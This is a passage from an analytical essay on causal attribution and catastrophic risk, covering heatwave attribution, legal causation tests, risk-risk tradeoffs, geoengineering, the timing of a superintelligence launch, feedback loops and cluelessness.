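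They use the European heatwave of 2003 as an example, taking the annual probability of such a summer to be 1 in 125 with human emissions and 1 in 1,250 without them. This gives a probability of necessity of 0.9 and a probability of sufficiency of 0.0072. Emissions were very likely a necessary cause of the heatwave, but they were far from guaranteeing it in that particular year. The inputs are illustrative. The underlying estimates ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 with emissions and from 1 in 350 to 1 in 2,500 without them, and these ranges overlap.

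The answer also depends on how one defines the event. If the event is at least one such heatwave in the 200 years up to 2003, both probabilities are about 0.8. That calculation assumes the climate was as warm throughout those two centuries as it was in 2003. Hannart and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, and a more accurate calculation would probably make the probability of sufficiency much lower.

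Distinguishing necessary from sufficient causes helps answer a common objection, that nobody can say emissions caused a particular weather event because every event has many causes. Hannart and colleagues reply that the objection depends on counting something as a cause only if it is both necessary and sufficient, a standard hardly anything meets. They think necessity is what matters for a judge. A planner needs both, necessity to estimate the benefits of cutting emissions and sufficiency to estimate the harm from letting them continue.

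More recent work traces the emissions back to the producers. In *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025) analysed 213 heatwaves between 2000 and 2023 and the 180 largest producers of fossil fuels and cement. They ran a simplified climate model with all emissions, then reran it once for each producer, leaving out that producer's carbon dioxide and methane. The difference in global temperature between the two runs is the producer's removal effect. All 180 producers together account for about 0.67°C of the 1.30°C of warming by 2023.

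Quilcaille and colleagues then divide the effect of climate change on each heatwave between the producers and all other causes. This is fairly easy for temperature, because in their statistical model a heatwave's intensity rises linearly with global temperature. Climate change made the median heatwave of 2000–2009 hotter by 1.36°C, of which 0.44°C came from the 14 largest producers and 0.22°C from the other 166.

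Producers' contributions to the probability of a heatwave cannot simply be added together. The study found that the emissions of each of the 180 producers were enough on their own to make between 16 and 53 heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely than in the preindustrial climate. Those counts sum to at least 2,880, but climate change as a whole made only 55 heatwaves that much more likely, so many producers' counts must include the same heatwaves.

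These counts are closer to measuring sufficiency than necessity. They describe what one producer's emissions could have made possible, and most of the heatwaves would still have been possible without that producer. A "possible" event may also still be very unlikely. A ten-thousandfold increase would raise a probability of one in a billion to only one in 100,000. Scientific American reported that the estimates for individual producers are often very uncertain, largely because the most extreme heatwaves are so rare. In a conference abstract, Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2026) describe their analysis as attributing "portions of risk and intensity" to major emitters, but "portions" suits the temperatures much better than the counts of heatwaves.

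### What courts ask

A court applying the but-for test to one small coal producer would nearly always find that the heatwave would have happened anyway. Halpern illustrates the difficulty with two companies that pollute a river. Company A dumps 100 kilograms, company B dumps 60, and the fish die.

| Amount needed to kill the fish | But-for causes |
|---|---|
| 120 kg | Both companies |
| 80 kg | Company A only |
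| 50 kg | Neither company |

If 50 kilograms is enough to kill the fish, each company can truthfully say that the other's pollution would have killed them anyway. Under the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, an event is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. Each company's pollution passes, since it was enough without the other's. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares this test with the definition based on causal models. The 80-kilogram case is harder. According to Halpern, the law would typically treat B as a contributing cause, but under the older versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition, B counts only if A could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms.

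When nobody knows what would have happened without the exposure, courts have often asked whether the exposure at least doubled the risk. If p₁ is more than twice p₀, the probability of necessity is above one half, which meets the civil standard of "more probable than not". Tian and Pearl call this rule conservative because the formula gives only a minimum for that probability when the exposure protects some people. An exposure that fails the test may therefore still be more likely than not to have caused the harm.

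Luo and colleagues describe a case in which the claim would have failed the test. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif*, decided by the UK Supreme Court in 2011, a person had developed mesothelioma, a cancer, after exposure to asbestos both at work and in the general environment. The workplace exposure had multiplied the risk by only about 1.18. Assuming that asbestos never prevents the disease, there was about a 15% probability that the person would not have developed it without that exposure. Luo and colleagues report that the court still held the employer fully responsible because the exposure had "materially increased the risk".

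A 15% chance that a cause was necessary is hard to reconcile with 100% of the liability if liability is supposed to measure causation. The two are easier to reconcile if the court wanted to avoid leaving victims without compensation whenever the science can't identify the source of a disease. The doubling test would not have helped to divide the blame in our model either, because both causes pass it easily. When both a war and a release have happened, the war has made the catastrophe five times as likely and the release has made it ten times as likely, even with the other held fixed.

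### Degrees of contribution in war

Moral philosophers disagree about whether causation comes in degrees, a question that matters for the ethics of killing in war. If people become legitimate targets by contributing to an unjust threat, voters, medics and munitions workers might all be legitimate targets. Some philosophers reply that most civilians contribute too little. Beebee and Kaiserman (2020) object in *Causal Contribution in War* that nobody making this reply has explained how to measure a contribution, and they propose a formula.

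One method considers a set of events that together were sufficient for an outcome, but would not have been if any one of them were removed. Each event's contribution is the probability of the outcome given that event and the background conditions, divided by the sum of these probabilities for all the events in the set. Suppose a drunk driver crashes in a rainstorm. If the probability of a crash was 0.9 given the drunkenness and 0.2 given the rain, the drunkenness contributed 0.9 / 1.1, or 82%, and the rain contributed 18%.

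The formula has an odd consequence when one cause affects another. Suppose that a war and a release together were certain to end the world, but neither could do so alone. The probability of catastrophe is then 10% given a war (the chance of a release) and 56% given a release (the chance that there was also a war). The release therefore contributes 85% and the war 15%. But the 56% is high partly because wars cause releases, so the formula increases the release's contribution because a release is evidence of war. If we instead use the 20% probability of war that applies when someone causes a release from outside, the release's contribution falls to 67%. I think this interventional version is better for assigning responsibility, although it still doesn't increase the war's contribution to reflect that the war made the release more likely.

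Another way to measure contribution is by distance. The legal philosopher Michael Moore has argued that causal strength fades with each event in a chain, which would make the release more of a cause than the war that led to it. Beebee and Kaiserman reply that any chain can have more or fewer steps depending on how finely we describe it. They compare a bomb whose slow fuse burns for days before the explosion kills someone with a bomb whose fuse fizzles out at once, but which lightning happens to set off seconds later. Lighting the fuse seems to have contributed much more to the death in the slow case, although it took far longer.

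Their own measure doesn't neatly separate soldiers from civilians either. Tightening a screw on a tank contributes very little if many people could have done it and someone would have checked it later, but it may contribute a great deal if only one specialist could have noticed that the screw was loose. Similarly, the group that releases the virus in Harth's story contributes a great deal if nobody else could have made the virus, and much less if several other groups were about to release one.

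## Side effects of reducing a risk

A government that wants to prevent a war has to do something, such as sign a treaty or enlarge its army, and that action will change other things besides the probability of war. War's removal effect of 1.86 percentage points doesn't include those changes, because it is calculated by imagining that there is no war, without specifying how anyone would prevent it.

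As with reducing obesity by exercise or by liposuction, the result depends on the method, which is why the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán has long argued that researchers should specify the intervention first. On a causal graph, the policy therefore needs a point of its own, with arrows to everything it affects:

policy → war → catastrophe

policy → pathogen release → catastrophe

Multiplying the fall in the probability of war by war's total effect leaves out the policy's direct effect on the probability of the release. When an action against one risk changes other risks, those changes are side effects of mitigation, and they can be larger than the intended effect.

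### A peace programme that raises the total risk

Suppose rival governments in the war-and-pathogen model deter each other from war by stockpiling dangerous pathogens. The probability of war falls from 20% to 15%, but because more laboratories now hold pathogens, the probability of a release rises from 10% to 15% in wartime and from 2% to 5% in peacetime.

| Catastrophes, in percentage points | Before | After |
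|---|---|---|
| War without a release | 0.900 | 0.638 |
| War and release | 1.000 | 1.125 |
| Release without a war | 0.160 | 0.425 |
| **Total risk** | **2.060** | **2.188** |

Under the last-link rule, only the top row counts as risk from war, so an office responsible for that risk could truthfully report a fall from 0.90% to 0.64%. Under the underlying-cause rule, the risk from war also falls, from 1.90% to 1.76%. But the total risk rises from 2.06% to 2.19%.

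The lower probability of war would by itself have reduced the total by 0.47 points, but the extra releases add 0.59. The stockpiles would have to lower the probability of war to about 13.9% to leave the total unchanged.

### The growth objection

Harth suggested asking how much an intervention on climate change would "mitigate" existential risk. In the discussion of *Existential Risk is a single category*, a commenter, ChristianKl, objected that this wording implies the intervention can only help. ChristianKl argued that climate change makes other risks worse by destroying capital, such as coastal buildings and fertile land, and that a richer society copes better with such losses. A policy that cuts emissions but slows growth could therefore do more harm than good.

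Harth agreed that "mitigate" was the wrong word but thought the objection was a reason to ask about total existential risk. Someone who asks only about existential risk "from climate change" could correctly conclude that the policy reduces it and never notice that the total has risen. This is a good reply, since the same thing happens with the stockpiles, but it leaves open whether climate policy raises the total.

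Ord's estimates put the whole contribution of climate change at roughly 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. A policy that eliminated all of it would raise the total risk if it also slowed growth enough to make every other risk between 1% and 7% larger. Nobody has measured how growth affects these risks, and researchers disagree even about the direction of the effect. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought wealth makes people safer, a view that the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World* sums up as "wealthier is healthier". But growth also pays for the research that produces new weapons.

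*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) cites economic models that support both slower and faster growth. In Charles Jones's model, rich people gain little from more consumption and a lot from more years of life, so it can be best to limit growth for the sake of safety. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's model, faster growth may raise the risk at first, but it also lets society afford heavy spending on protection sooner. Climate change can also slow growth, so a policy to reduce it may recover some of its cost.

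### Target risks and countervailing risks

Regulators met this problem long before anyone considered it for existential risk. In the 1995 book *Risk versus Risk*, Graham and Wiener distinguish the target risk, which a policy aims to reduce, from countervailing risks, which it increases. *Risk-risk tradeoffs* (2017) repeats one of their examples. The United States stopped logging in large parts of the Pacific Northwest to protect the spotted owl, then imported cellulose from less sustainable sources, such as Siberian forests and Brazilian eucalyptus plantations.

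Graham and Wiener classify tradeoffs by whether the countervailing risk is of the same kind as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people. A difference in either respect can make the risks hard to compare. Early airbags saved adults but killed some children, and counting the total deaths doesn't fully settle whether that is fair. Extinction raises neither difficulty, because it is the same outcome whatever causes it and it happens to everyone. The comparison therefore depends only on the overall probability of extinction, which supports Harth's view of existential risk as a single category. However, estimating that probability is much harder than counting deaths in car crashes.

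A planner may also avoid the tradeoff. *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* (Wiener, 2020) recommends looking for "risk-superior moves", which reduce several risks together instead of exchanging one for another. If a hotline between leaders cut the probability of war to 15% without any new pathogens, it would lower the total risk by the full 0.47 points.

### Measured side effects

Medicine has unusually good records of the harm done by treatment, which doctors call iatrogenic. Wiener applied the word to regulation in *Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (1998). He cites a study in which trained reviewers examined over 30,000 records from more than 50 hospitals in New York State. Treatment had injured the patient in 3.7% of hospital stays, and 14% of those injuries were fatal, which is about one death for every 200 stays. The study measured only the harm from treatment and did not count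 the patients whom the hospitals saved.

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut down about half of its nuclear capacity. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data on power stations to predict how the other stations would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They estimated that coal power and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. They put the phase-out's cost to society at roughly $12 billion a year, far more than even the highest estimates of the benefit from avoiding nuclear accidents and waste.

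The 1,100 deaths were calculated from pollution levels, so nobody can identify the victims. The figure also depends on how Germany closed its reactors. The phase-out would have caused fewer deaths if Germany had closed coal stations first and replaced the reactors with wind farms.

People also create countervailing risks when they try to protect themselves. After the hijackings of September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared road deaths over the next twelve months with those in earlier years and estimated that about 1,500 more people had died, around six times as many as were aboard the four hijacked planes. But a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other reasons for the increase.

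Another possible side effect is risk compensation, in which people who feel safer behave more dangerously. The evidence for it is mixed. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman compared American road deaths under new car safety standards with a projection from earlier years, and concluded that riskier driving had cancelled out the benefit. In a later experiment in Munich, drivers of taxis with antilock brakes drove more aggressively than drivers of taxis without them, and had about as many accidents.

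In a 2003 study of seat belts across the United States, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found little sign that belts make drivers careless. Belts protect only the people inside a car, so if drivers had become careless, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died as belt use rose, but Cohen and Einav found no significant evidence of this. Belts reduced deaths overall, though by less than the government had estimated.

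Compensation can also offset only part of the benefit. If a seat belt halves the chance of dying in a crash but its wearers crash 20% more often, their risk of death still falls by 40%. The risk to pedestrians rises by 20%, however, so whether total deaths rise or fall depends on what share of the victims were pedestrians before people wore belts.

### Assessing actions together

Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, propose to study all the major risks and the actions against them in one analysis. They define the expected cost-effectiveness of an action a as

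(P(∗) − P(a)) / C(a) × X

where P(∗) is the probability of a global catastrophe without the action, P(a) is the probability with it, C(a) is its cost and X is the severity of a catastrophe. Both probabilities cover catastrophes from every cause, so the formula includes side effects automatically. The stockpiling programme gets a negative score however cheap it is.

Severity cancels out when we compare two actions, so nobody has to put a value on the whole human future. Baum and Barrett acknowledge that this treats all catastrophes as equally severe, and that the cancellation is questionable if the loss is infinite. A practical drawback of treating them as equal is that an action that turned some extinctions into temporary collapses would score zero.

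Baum and Barrett say an action has synergies when it reduces several risks. Their main example is resilience. Spare capacity in supply chains would help society keep working through many kinds of disaster, and food stocks and other local supplies would help survivors if society stopped working. Growing food with little sunlight would be useful after a nuclear war, an asteroid impact or a large volcanic eruption. Resilience doesn't help against a disaster that kills everyone immediately, but Baum and Barrett think few catastrophes would do that.

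Synergies also make exact probabilities less important. If a resilience programme cut the chance of catastrophe by a quarter in every combination of war and release, it would cut the total risk by a quarter however likely war was. Whether a tradeoff is worthwhile depends much more on the numbers. If the stockpiles had raised the peacetime release rate to 3% instead of 5%, the total risk would have fallen to 2.02%, making the stockpiles worthwhile. *Global Catastrophes* (Baum and Barrett, 2018) gives nuclear power as an example of a tradeoff, since it reduces the risk from climate change but raises the risk from nuclear weapons.

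Choosing actions under a fixed budget resembles packing a knapsack with the most valuable items that fit. But the value of an action can depend on which others are chosen, so Baum and Barrett recommend assessing whole suites of actions. Suppose better laboratory security would halve the probability of a release in both war and peace, whatever it was before. It would then reduce that probability by less if another action had already lowered it.

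| Actions | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 2.06% |
| Stockpiles | 2.19% |
| Laboratory security | 1.53% |
| Stockpiles and laboratory security | 1.47% |
| Hotline and laboratory security | 1.17% |

The stockpiles raise the risk by 0.13 points on their own but lower it by 0.06 points once the laboratories are secure. A planner who scored each action separately would therefore reject the stockpiles whether or not the laboratories were secure. The hotline is still the better way to prevent war.

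### Cooling the planet with aerosols

Stratospheric aerosol injection would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. In *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, Tang and Kemp (2021) examine how it could contribute to a global catastrophe, which they define as the loss of 10–25% of humanity along with serious disruption to critical systems. Injection might cause such a catastrophe directly, interact with other hazards, or add to smaller stresses that spread through the world economy. It might also create a latent risk, which stays dormant until another disaster triggers it.

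The known direct effects of stratospheric aerosol injection don't seem large enough to cause a global catastrophe. Injection could reduce monsoon rainfall and change where diseases spread. Some studies predict higher maize yields in China, and one predicts lower groundnut yields in India. Tang and Kemp can't rule out an unforeseen ecological disaster, but they found no specific way for one to happen. They also think injection is unlikely to trigger another global hazard unless states go to war over it.

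A major concern about injecting particles to cool the planet is what would happen if the injections stopped. The particles mask warming without removing greenhouse gases, and half of them are gone after about eight months. If they weren't replaced, the masked warming would return within several years, which researchers call termination shock. By one estimate, this becomes a danger once the particles mask about 0.6°C of warming, and by another, about 0.4°C. Restarting within several months would prevent the shock, but a disaster that grounded the aircraft might also prevent a restart. After a nuclear war, for example, smoke would first add to the artificial cooling, and then survivors would face rapid warming.

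Injection thus creates an interaction between hazards, making the likely outcomes of climate change milder but some unlikely outcomes much worse. Whether it lowers the overall risk of catastrophe depends on the chance of a global shock that stops the injections, as the invented probabilities below show.

| | No global shock | Global shock |
|---|---|---|
| Without injection | 2% | 7% |
| With injection | 0.5% | 25% |

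Injection lowers the risk by 1.5 points if there is no shock and raises it by 18 points if there is one. It reduces the total risk only if the probability of a shock is below 1.5 / 19.5, or about 7.7%. Tang and Kemp cite an estimate of 0.9% a year for an inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia. At a constant rate, that would be a 36% chance over fifty years. Estimates of the chance of an extreme solar storm in roughly the next decade, which could disable satellites and power grids, range from 0.46% to 20.3%.

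Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argue that the danger of termination shock is exaggerated, because injection is so cheap that the large economies could afford to restart it even after losing three-quarters of their output. Tang and Kemp reply that governments don't reliably buy cheap protection. Another three billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine would have been worth $17.4 trillion and cost at most $120 billion, yet production stayed far too low. This is good evidence against assuming a rational response, but vaccinating the world takes many governments, whereas a single surviving country might restart the injections for its own benefit. Tang and Kemp themselves worry that countries acting alone could cool the planet too much.

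They don't try to settle whether injection would be worse than warming. They think a thin layer of particles would probably be safe under good international management, but states are most likely to turn to injection when warming is extreme and cooperation has failed. The prospect of a technical solution could also weaken efforts to cut emissions, a form of risk compensation by governments that would leave more warming for the particles to mask.

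### Launching a superintelligence to reduce other risks

*The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) describes a choice between using a technology that might fail catastrophically and living without its benefits. Geoengineering and advanced AI are two examples. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, could destroy humanity if its goals were unsafe, but if they were safe, it might prevent pandemics, wars and other disasters. Baum and Barrett conclude that the decision to launch one depends on both the danger of the AI and the danger of not launching it. Delaying the launch is a way to reduce the risk from AI, but it also leaves people exposed for longer to the disasters that a safe superintelligence might prevent.

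*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) compares risks such as nuclear war, which accumulate for as long as the world remains vulnerable, with the risk from launching a superintelligence, which comes all at once. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would reduce this by about one percentage point. A year's delay would then be worthwhile unless it added more than one percentage point of other risk. Natural hazards add only 0.0001 points a year. All the risks in Ord's table except AI, spread evenly over the century, add about 0.09 points a year.

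On these figures, a delay removes about eleven times as much risk as it adds. But the added risk may not be spread evenly over the years, since new weapons could make later years more dangerous. A delay could also make the eventual AI riskier, for instance if computing power kept accumulating and then allowed a sudden jump in ability.

Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) gives a rule for when to stop waiting. Let S be the probability that humanity survives until the launch, and r the probability that the launch causes extinction. The chance of getting through both is S × (1 − r). Waiting lowers S at the background extinction rate, λ, and raises 1 − r as safety improves, so the best moment is when the two proportional rates are equal. If r shrinks at a constant rate k, that happens when

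r = λ / (k + λ)

If the background risk is 0.1% a year and the launch risk shrinks by 10% a year, humanity should launch once the launch risk falls to about 1%.

Governments may accept more risk than this because they care most about their own survival. By the same formula, a government that sees a 1% chance each year of its own destruction would launch at about 9% risk. Binder infers that publishing a safety technique could increase existential risk by making a launch attractive to such a government while launching was still too dangerous for humanity. This is another form of risk compensation, but publication does harm only if waiting longer would have led to something better, such as a treaty. If the government would otherwise have waited and launched at 9%, and the technique leads it to launch at 5%, publication has made the world safer.

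Self-interest can also favour a pause. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), pausing becomes a state's best response to its rival once the catastrophic risk is high enough, and that threshold depends on the gap between their capabilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) instead emphasises that a collective action problem keeps developers racing even if they are worried about catastrophe, and proposes a treaty to solve it.

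How much risk is worth taking depends heavily on which benefits count. Bostrom's 2026 paper counts only benefits to people already alive, and most of these come from curing ageing. If people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 after a successful launch, launching immediately increases their life expectancy if the risk of universal death is below 97%. If they would have only 60 years after a successful launch, the limit falls to 33%. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the benefit is faster economic growth. With growth of 30% a year, a discount rate of 3% and fairly strong risk aversion, a planner would accept an extinction risk of at most about 0.0028%, because even enormous wealth adds little to the value of being alive.

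| Analysis | Main benefit of a launch | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| *The Economics of p(doom)* | Higher consumption | 0.0028% |
| *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* | Protection from other extinction risks | 1% |
| Bostrom | Longer lives for people now alive | 97% |

The comparison isn't exact, because Bostrom's 97% is for launching immediately instead of never, while Binder's 1% allows for waiting. When Bostrom adds the option to wait, the best choice in many of his models is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full use. Only Binder's figure measures how a launch changes total existential risk. Bostrom's depends partly on the lives saved by curing ageing, and deaths from old age do not by themselves threaten humanity's survival.

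In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, ignores what most people want, and does not discuss asking for their consent. A reply in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* defends the narrow focus as a way to analyse one element of a complicated ethical question at a time. That is reasonable if someone later combines the elements, and Bostrom does leave the interests of future generations for later work, but the 97% figure is a poor guide to policy until that is done.

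Hope that a superintelligence will solve other problems may also lead people to neglect other risks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the argument that only aligning AI with human goals needs work now, because an aligned superintelligence would handle the remaining problems and a misaligned one would make them irrelevant. This argument doesn't cover disasters that could happen before a superintelligence is launched. Reducing those risks now would also make it safer to delay the launch.

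### Speculative side effects as a veto

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause in AI development, or a campaign for one, could backfire. For example, research might move to military programmes or less careful countries, and enforcement might require a dangerously powerful state. He doesn't estimate how likely any of these effects is. An opponent could write a similar list about almost any policy, so a government that waited until every objection was answered would almost never act.

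In *Redistributing Risk* (1985), Whipple describes cases where a ban on one hazard led people to choose another. He admits that nobody knows how common such cases are, and that many, if not most, safety measures work without conspicuously shifting risk. Some critics suspect political motives behind such arguments. Esty writes in *What's the Risk in Risk?* that the US Environmental Protection Agency removed risk from its guiding principles in the 1990s, reportedly at the request of environmental leaders. Many environmentalists thought that risk analysis obstructed regulation. In *Geoengineering*, the climate economist Gernot Wagner observes that people who complain of moral hazard, the idea that protection encourages recklessness, usually already dislike the policy.

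The remedy is to estimate the side effect's probability and size, as we would for the intended effect. Suppose analysts aren't sure that the pathogen stockpiles would cause any extra releases. The reduction in war lowers the total risk by 0.47 points, and the extra releases would add 0.59 if they occurred. On average, the programme still lowers the risk unless the analysts are at least 78% confident in the side effect. If they give it only a 10% chance, it adds an average of 0.06 points and shouldn't stop the programme.

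Some side effects are too distant to estimate even roughly. The rest should be held to the same standard whether they are helpful or harmful. Burning less coal to limit climate change also makes the air cleaner, so an opponent who counts the lost economic growth should also count the lives that cleaner air saves.

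## How far indirect effects can be followed

Harth said that looking at total existential risk would stop people from ignoring some of a factor's effects. ChristianKl, the commenter who raised the growth objection, thought Harth was deluded to believe that anyone could look more than fifty years ahead without ignoring something.

A war can change which governments survive and what weapons their successors build, and no model includes all of these effects. The total effect can still be the right thing to estimate, just as a company's debts include the ones its accountant hasn't found. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a forum post that shares its title with a paper by the philosopher James Lenman, makes the same distinction in ethics between what matters and what anyone can reliably track. A researcher who can follow the effects of war for only ten years should therefore report the result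 as an incomplete estimate of the total. Its usefulness depends on how large the missing part could be.

### The cost of stopping early

The missing part can be very large when effects feed back on their own causes. Suppose the loss of an arms treaty permanently raises the tension between two rivals by one point. Both buy more weapons, which raises tension by another half point. That leads to more weapons and another quarter point, and so on. If each round is g times the size of the one before, the full effect is

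1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g)

as long as g is between −1 and 1. A modeller who counts the first round and two returns of the loop gets the following results.

| Strength of the loop (g) | Full effect | First round plus two returns | Proportion of the full effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.75 | 88% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.71 | 27% |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 113% |

A loop with a strength of 0.9 needs nineteen returns to reach 88%. The last row shows a stabilising loop, in which each change provokes a partial correction, as when rising tension frightens the rivals into talks. Stopping early then overstates the effect, by half if only the first round is counted.

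The effects of strong loops are also harder to estimate. If the true strength could be 0.05 above or below 0.5, the full effect is between 1.8 and 2.2 times the initial effect. The same error around 0.9 gives a range from 6.7 to 20 times. At a strength of 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the effect grows until something else stops it, such as bankruptcy or war.

### Drawing a loop over time

The academics who disliked Clare's model of great-power war complained that it had no feedback loops. The usual method for interventions can't handle a loop directly, because it calculates each factor after its causes, and in a loop each factor is a cause of the other. Modellers solve this by giving each factor a separate point for each date:

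tension in 2030 → weapons in 2031 → tension in 2032 → weapons in 2033

No arrow points backwards in time, so the usual method works again. The analyst now also has to specify when the intervention happens, because scrapping weapons in 2031 is different from keeping stocks low every year.

Some loops are unimportant. In the war-and-pathogen model, suppose a release the world survives raises the probability of war in the next period from 20% to 40%. Preventing releases in the first period then lowers the risk over both periods by 1.08 percentage points, compared with 1.04 points without the loop. The difference is small because only 2.4% of periods have a release that the world survives, and the extra probability of war adds 1.86 points of risk after each such release.

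The share of a loop's full effect that occurs within fifty years depends on how long each pass around the loop takes. For a loop with a strength of 0.9, that share is 94% if each pass takes two years, but only 47% if each takes ten.

A computer can do the arithmetic easily, even with many factors. A graph of ten factors over fifty years has 500 points, but it needs at most 100 numbers to describe its links if each link keeps the same strength from year to year. That assumption is hard to defend over fifty years because new technology can change how strongly one factor affects another. A modeller working before the technology was invented would have no reason to allow for that change.

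### When omitted effects cancel

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves argues that the effects of even trivial acts don't fade away. Someone who helps an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which can change which child a couple conceives that day. Everything that child and its descendants do is then an effect of helping the old lady. Modellers often hope that whatever they leave out will fade away or cancel, and the philosopher J. J. C. Smart likewise compared remote consequences to the furthest ripples on a pond.

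These effects probably won't cancel out either. If an act has 100 further effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, their sum will be about 8 units from zero on average. With 10,000 effects, the average distance is about 80. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one act will turn out better than another.

In a risk model, the probabilities of indirect effects can cancel exactly. Helping an old lady might lead to the birth of a murderous dictator in the next century, but so might not helping her, and nobody has any reason to think one more likely than the other. If the two are equally likely, they don't change the expected value of helping her.

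Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when the evidence doesn't favour any of them. The principle can give contradictory probabilities. If someone knows only that a book's cover is a single colour, dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red" makes red 50% likely, but dividing them into ten colours makes it 10% likely. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle fails but thinks some restricted version must be true, since people rely on this kind of reasoning when they bet on a coin or interpret a medical trial. The two stories about the dictator are exact mirror images, so they are a good case for applying a restricted version.

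Other omitted effects can't be assumed to cancel out. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bed nets to protect children from malaria. Saving children's lives also affects population size, and there are serious arguments that this is good and serious arguments that it is bad. Foreign funding for health care might also make citizens less likely to demand it from their own governments. Greaves uses the term "complex cluelessness" for cases like this, where there are reasons to expect better long-run results from each option and it is unclear how to weigh them against each other. The reasons on each side need not be equally strong.

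Clare's model of war leaves out the effect of international tension on cooperation, which is the same as setting that effect to zero. But an effect that could raise or lower the risk may still be large. The same is true of climate policy's effect on existential risk through economic growth. By contrast, a modeller can safely ignore the possibility that a peace treaty will change which children are born, unless there is reason to expect those children to be more or less dangerous than others.

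One response to complex cluelessness is to choose a single best-guess probability and act on it. Greaves also explores letting people hold a range of probabilities when the evidence doesn't support a single one. But a wide range can leave options unranked. Suppose the known effects of a climate policy lower existential risk by 0.2 percentage points, and its omitted effects could change the risk by up to one point in either direction. The maximality rule permits an option unless some alternative is better on every probability in the range, so a government could adopt the policy or reject it. Andreas Mogensen argues in a draft paper, *Maximal Cluelessness*, that this rule is in tension with many of the priority rankings that effective altruists have proposed.

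Philosophers disagree about how far the problem of cluelessness extends. Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, argues on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if the results of any single act are unpredictable. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is therefore a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

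### Risk from inside the global system

A more radical criticism is that following effects from one factor to the next misses the source of much of the risk. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) argue in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* that much of it comes from hazards and vulnerabilities that arise inside the global system, the worldwide network of economic, political and social relations that most people depend on. The system can also amplify a small hazard into a large loss, as when a single container ship blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021 and cost billions of dollars in lost trade. People's reactions can make a shock worse too. For example, when world food prices jump, governments may restrict trade, which pushes prices up further.

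The number of connections matters as well as their strength. Suppose a change in any factor changes each of five others by a tenth as much in the same direction. Each step then adds half as much as the step before, and the total change across all factors is twice the initial change. If each factor instead affects nine others, each step adds nine-tenths as much as the step before, and the total is ten times the initial change, although no link is stronger. A modeller who checked the links one at a time might dismiss them all as weak.

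Connections can protect people from small shocks while exposing them to larger ones. Arnscheidt and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which 100 ladders lean against a wall. Tying them together makes each ladder much less likely to fall, but if one falls, they all do. Suppose a loose ladder has a 1% chance of falling and the tied set has a 0.1% chance. Tying them cuts the average number of falls from 1 to 0.1, but raises the chance of losing all 100 from practically zero to 1 in 1,000. A model with one factor for each ladder would leave out the rope, which creates nearly all the risk of losing every ladder.

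The war-and-pathogen model has a similar gap. Its 50% probability of catastrophe when a war and a pathogen release coincide also depends on hospitals, food stocks and trade, which the model leaves out. If the world became fragile enough to double every probability of catastrophe in the model, the total risk would double to 4.12%, even though neither a war nor a release had become more likely.

Arnscheidt and colleagues give a framework for thinking about indirect effects, which they say isn't a complete causal model. They don't estimate how much of the risk is systemic. Calculating a removal effect wouldn't settle that, because removing all vulnerability would prevent every catastrophe. Their argument is most useful as a reason to include factors that lists of hazards omit, such as spare capacity or crop diversity.

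Arnscheidt and colleagues distinguish complicated systems, such as a jet engine, from complex ones, which adapt and whose full state they think nobody can know. This distinction raises a doubt about borrowing methods from engineering, because an engineer can largely predict how a jet engine will behave from its parts. If they are right about complex systems, ignorance limits a forecast for next year as well as one for fifty years from now.

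### Ranking actions with a partial model

People can compare two actions without a complete model, because effects that both actions share cancel out. The philosopher Fred Feldman argued that people are clueless about expected value because they would have to estimate it for each act. Greaves replies that they only need to estimate the difference between the acts' expected values.

In the model, the pathogen stockpiles reduce the probability of war by as much as the hotline between leaders does. Most effects of the extra peace, even a century later, would therefore be the same either way, and the comparison depends mainly on the extra pathogens, which make the stockpiles worse. Comparing the hotline with better laboratory security is much harder because they work in different ways, so few of their long-run effects cancel out. The hotline lowers the total risk by 0.47 points and laboratory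 security lowers it by 0.53, but the ranking would reverse if the hotline also built enough trust to lower the risk by another 0.07 points.

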